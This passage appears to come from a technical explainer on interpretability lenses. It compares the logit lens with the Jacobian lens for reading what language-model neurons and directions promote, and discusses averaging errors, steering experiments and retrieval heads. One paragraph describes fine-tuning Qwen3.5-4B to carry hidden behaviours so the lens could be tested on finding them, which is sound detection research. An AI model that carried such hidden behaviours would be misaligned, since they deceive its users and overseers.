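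Because t′ can be later than t, the lens includes effects that attention carries to later tokens. So a word can rank highly if the stream makes the model more likely to produce it at position t or later. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. It also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical.

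For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the residual stream just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise to the readout. Their readout therefore leaves out anything the last layer adds or erases in response to a neuron.

### The token list as one term

The ordinary token list is part of the Jacobian readout. At any position, the final stream is the earlier stream plus everything that later components add, written here as r:

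h_final,t = h_ℓ,t + r_t

Taking the derivative with respect to the earlier stream gives

∂h_final,t / ∂h_ℓ,t = I + ∂r_t / ∂h_ℓ,t

The identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, is the direct path. It appears only when both streams are at the same position, because the direct path never moves between positions. Let S be the average response of later components at the same position, and F the average of the summed effects on later positions. For a neuron in layer ℓ with output vector w, the readout is then

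W_U J w = W_U w + W_U S w + W_U F w

The first term is the token list, apart from the normalisation gain. The logit lens assumes that S and F are zero.

With F included, a neuron that fires at *France* can have *Paris* on its list even if it promotes *Paris* only two tokens later. The list is then useful for describing the neuron, but it no longer shows which prediction the neuron affects. Leaving out F makes the comparison with the token list fairer. Gurnee and colleagues tested a version restricted to the same position, and their main results did not depend on the restriction.

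The Jacobian lens doesn't help with entropy neurons in the last layer. No components come after them, so J is the identity matrix, and the readout, like the token list, doesn't show their effect on the normalisation scale.

### Averaging over contexts

In the two-token example, a neuron writes (2, 0), and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 from A and adds 0.5 to B for every unit it reads. Suppose the later neuron is active in only half of all contexts, because other components keep its input far below zero in the rest:

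| | First row of the Jacobian | Second row | Effect of (2, 0) on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later neuron active | 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Later neuron inactive | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.65, 0 | 0.25, 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The averaged readout is (1.3, 0.5). It correctly shows that the neuron can promote B, which the token list misses. But it ranks A first, which is wrong wherever the later neuron is active. The neuron also doesn't have an effect of (1.3, 0.5) in any context. The averaged readout would rank B first only if the later neuron were active in more than five sixths of contexts, and that ranking would be wrong in the others.

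The average can also cover the wrong contexts. Many neurons fire on only a small part of ordinary text, but J averages over all of it. If the first neuron fires only in contexts where the later one is active, its effect is always (0.6, 1.0), yet the readout is still (1.3, 0.5). A researcher could avoid this by averaging only over positions where the neuron fires. This would require only the matrix's product with w, not the whole matrix.

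According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each cluster. In the example, this could separate (0.6, 1.0) from (2, 0). But the method then combines the eight matrices into one, with weights chosen to make known intermediate steps readable, so each neuron still gets a single list.

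### When a small change is a poor guide

Even without averaging, a Jacobian can give an inaccurate estimate of a neuron's effect because it describes the response to very small changes, and a neuron's write can be large enough to switch a later neuron on or off.

Suppose other components contribute −1.5 to the later neuron's input in the example. The first neuron adds 2, so the input is 0.5 and the later neuron is active. The Jacobian at this point is (0.6, 1.0), which ranks B first. But ablating the first neuron lowers the later neuron's output only from 0.5 to 0, because a ReLU's output can't go below zero. The total effect is therefore (1.65, 0.25), which ranks A first and is closer to the ordinary token list than to the Jacobian.

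### Comparison with the logit lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate word, which appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They scored each lens by the highest rank it gave that word in any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations, and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. Averaging over as few as ten prompts was enough for it to beat the other two lenses.

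On the question about Mars, the Jacobian lens's top-ranked word changed from *color* to *Mars* to *red* as depth increased. The logit lens also found *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but gave only fragments such as *vah* and *valea* in the lower 58% of the model.

A lens can read out a word that plays no part in the computation, so the researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the stream. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the others. This result is better evidence than the rankings are that the Jacobian lens finds directions later layers use.

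The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers. In roughly the first third of the model, neither gives meaningful readouts. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words or the average Jacobian fails to capture it. The Jacobian lens has therefore not yet proved better than the token list for early neurons.

The researchers list other limits. The lens can output only single tokens, so *blackmail* shows up as *black*. It gives an unordered collection of words without showing how they are related. Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle layers. The researchers still find the logit lens useful because it reveals much of the same content in the layers where it works.

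### From the stream to single neurons

These tests used the whole stream, but a single neuron contributes only a small part of it. Gurnee and colleagues say their lens can also be applied to weights, and they compared neurons' weights with its word directions. For each neuron, they searched for the closest match in an equal mix of word directions and neuron weights from neighbouring layers. The closest match was a word direction for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60% to 65% in the middle layers.

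This is encouraging for middle-layer neurons, but being closer to a word than to other neurons is an easy standard to meet. Another test measured how strongly the next MLP responds to different directions. The MLP responded up to ten times as strongly to word directions as to random ones, but no more strongly to neurons' output vectors than to random directions. A typical output vector therefore doesn't seem to be mainly a word direction. Neither test compares the words on a neuron's Jacobian list with the effect of ablating it.

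Many neurons may have no clear list. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to directions from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the stream into many features. Even in the best layers, only about 15% of the features had readouts concentrated on a few words, not counting those that promote the next token. The others included features for the first digit of a page range in a citation and for the loop variable in code. A neuron with such a function would be hard to interpret through either lens.

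Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lens on weights in a case where they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviours, such as working a certain topic into its answers, and found the directions that fine-tuning had most changed in what the model's weights write to the stream. They then multiplied these directions by W_U, with and without J in between, and checked how highly a word naming the behaviour ranked.

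The Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank after combining all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined rank in all 12 settings and put the word in the top ten in 11 of them. The better average clearly helped, though all 12 settings used the same base model.

A researcher would use the same calculation for a neuron, with W_U J w in place of W_U w. But each direction combines changes to many weights, and the score depends on a single expected word, not on the order of the whole list. A direct test would be to ablate individual neurons on text that activates them and check whether the list from W_U w or the one from W_U J w better predicts the changes in the logits.

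Oskin describes a component's output in terms of the layer that reads it, rather than translating it into final logits. For each candidate token, he places the token in many contexts and averages the resulting input to that layer, which gives a token table specific to the layer. He measured how well the outputs of components in the middle of his model matched the components reading them. The correlation was −0.02 when he used W_U for the output side and +0.28 when he used the reading layer's table for both sides. The second correlation is still weak, but the first would have suggested that the components weren't connected at all.

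### Writing with the two lenses

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) used both lenses to edit the stream of Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers. Their prompts listed five countries with their capitals and ended with a new country, such as France. The researchers tried to change the model's answer from *Paris* to another capital, such as *Tokyo*.

Each lens provides a direction for a word such as *Tokyo*. The logit lens uses the word's vector u in W_U, and the Jacobian lens uses Jᵀu, the direction that raises the word's score fastest on average. The researchers added one of these directions to the residual stream at the last token, scaled to match the stream's norm. From layer 7 onwards, adding the logit-lens direction produced the target word for at least 90% of 79 items. The Jacobian direction reached that rate only from layer 28.

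They also tried replacing the country. At the token *France*, they removed the part of the stream along the direction for *France* and added twice as much along the direction for *Japan*. The model then had to work out *Tokyo* itself. At layer 20, this worked for 73% of 100 pairs with the Jacobian directions and 2% with the logit-lens directions. On a similar task about products and the companies that make them, the best result for the Jacobian directions was 45%, compared with 16% for the logit-lens directions at the same layer.

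Zahedi and colleagues explain that the logit-lens direction travels along the stream to the output almost unchanged, whereas later layers usually turn the Jacobian direction into the word. The Jacobian direction is therefore useful at the country's token, where the model still has to derive the answer. It may also have been at a disadvantage at the last token because it includes effects on later words, while the experiment scored only the next one.

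### Large additions and ordinary neurons

The result from layer 7 is weaker support for token lists in early layers than it first appears, because the added vector was as long as the whole stream, and a single neuron usually writes a much shorter one.

Size matters because later layers normalise their input, so their response can't keep growing in proportion to the added vector. The direct path has no such limit before the final normalisation. Suppose each unit of a vector adds 1 to A directly and makes later layers add 3 to B, up to a maximum of 6:

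| Size of the addition | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |

A neuron that writes one unit promotes mainly B, but adding ten units in an experiment would make it appear to promote mainly A. Large additions therefore favour the logit lens. They show that a very large vector can reach the output despite the later layers, but they don't show that a neuron's ordinary output does.

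The country swaps changed the stream by only 1% to 5% of its length, which is probably closer to the change a neuron makes, and the Jacobian directions worked better there. But the swaps were also made at a different token and had a different aim, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Adding a neuron's own output vector in several sizes, starting from its usual one, would be more informative.

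The angle between u and Jᵀu does not depend on their lengths. Over 203 words, the average cosine between them was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Since J contains the identity, Jᵀu is u plus the contribution of the later layers. If that contribution is perpendicular to u, the cosine equals the length of u divided by the length of Jᵀu, so the direct term makes up about a seventeenth of the length at layer 8 and nearly a third at layer 20. The direct term's share is lower if the lens sums effects on later tokens, as the reference code does. Even so, a layer-8 neuron's token list and its Jacobian list could have almost nothing in common.

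### Words that the average misses

On antonyms and English–French translation, swapping words with either lens succeeded at most 7% of the time. Copying the entire stream at the word's position from a prompt containing the new word succeeded 80% to 88% of the time, so the stream contained the information but the lens directions didn't capture it.

Zahedi and colleagues suspect that averaging is responsible. The Jacobian lens ranked country names first or second at their own positions from layer 1, but at layer 4 it ranked the antonym and translation words only about 200th. Words with more dictionary meanings ranked worse (WordNet lists 24 for *flat* and one for *decorative*). A word with many meanings leads to different continuations in different texts, so its average effect may be weak, just as the average in the two-token example hides what happens in each context. But common words also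 tend to have more meanings, so word frequency could explain part of the pattern.

A neuron that responds to such a word could have the same problem. Its Jacobian list might be uninformative even if the neuron has a strong effect in each text.

A clear readout doesn't show that the model uses a direction at that position. When Gemma completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Jacobian lens showed *Texas* both at *Dallas* and, from layer 23, at the last token. Swapping the state at the city's token produced the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last token worked for at most 8%, and on the Dallas question it made the model answer *California* instead of *Sacramento*. The lens can't distinguish these cases because it uses the same matrix at every position.

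### Retrieval heads and the need for patching

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) compares direct effects with patching. The paper looks for attention heads that find an answer in a long text when the question shares no words with the relevant passage. For example, a head might attend to *Eiffel Tower* and write towards *Yuki*, the name of a person in the text. Each head's score is the amount it directly adds to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, minus the amount it adds from an equal length of other text.

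Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B together, by replacing the vectors that control where they attend with averages, lowered the model's score from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top 50 from an earlier method, which looks for heads that attend to the same token the model then writes, lowered it only to 0.292. When the new scoring procedure counted only attention, disabling its top 50 lowered the score to 0.148. Disabling heads that added to the answer's logit mainly from irrelevant text made little difference, so a large direct contribution was not enough by itself to make a head important.

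The scores poorly predicted which individual heads mattered most. Only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten according to activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore advise reading their list as a group of heads that matter together.

The direct score may favour late heads because it ignores later layers. To check this, the researchers repeated the scoring on Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, which applies a linear correction for those layers, and the highest-scoring heads were still in late layers. Patching on the two smaller models also favoured upper layers. The tuned lens therefore confirmed the general location of the heads, but it was tested on a different model from the patching, so the result doesn't show whether it would have made the top-ten lists more similar.

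Some disagreement will probably remain. Patching one head includes the response of any other heads that compensate for it on that prompt, while a linear readout of the head's output applies the same map to every prompt. Also, no choice of J can give the right list for a neuron that changes where a later head attends, because the tokens the neuron promotes depend on the surrounding words.

Unlike RelP and the second-order effect in CLIP, the Jacobian lens includes changes in attention when it calculates the slopes for each prompt. But averaging over prompts with different words in the attended positions removes most of what is specific to each prompt. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they held attention fixed, and sometimes found directions with stronger effects.

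A claim about what a neuron does on a particular prompt therefore still requires patching or ablation. The Jacobian lens is most useful for choosing which neurons to test this way. Calculating J takes one backward pass per stream dimension for each prompt, but it only has to be done once per model. Each neuron's list then takes only a matrix multiplication. Neurons whose Jacobian and ordinary lists disagree are good candidates for patching. A sample of the others needs checking too, because A tops both lists in the two-token example even though the neuron mainly promotes B in half of all contexts.
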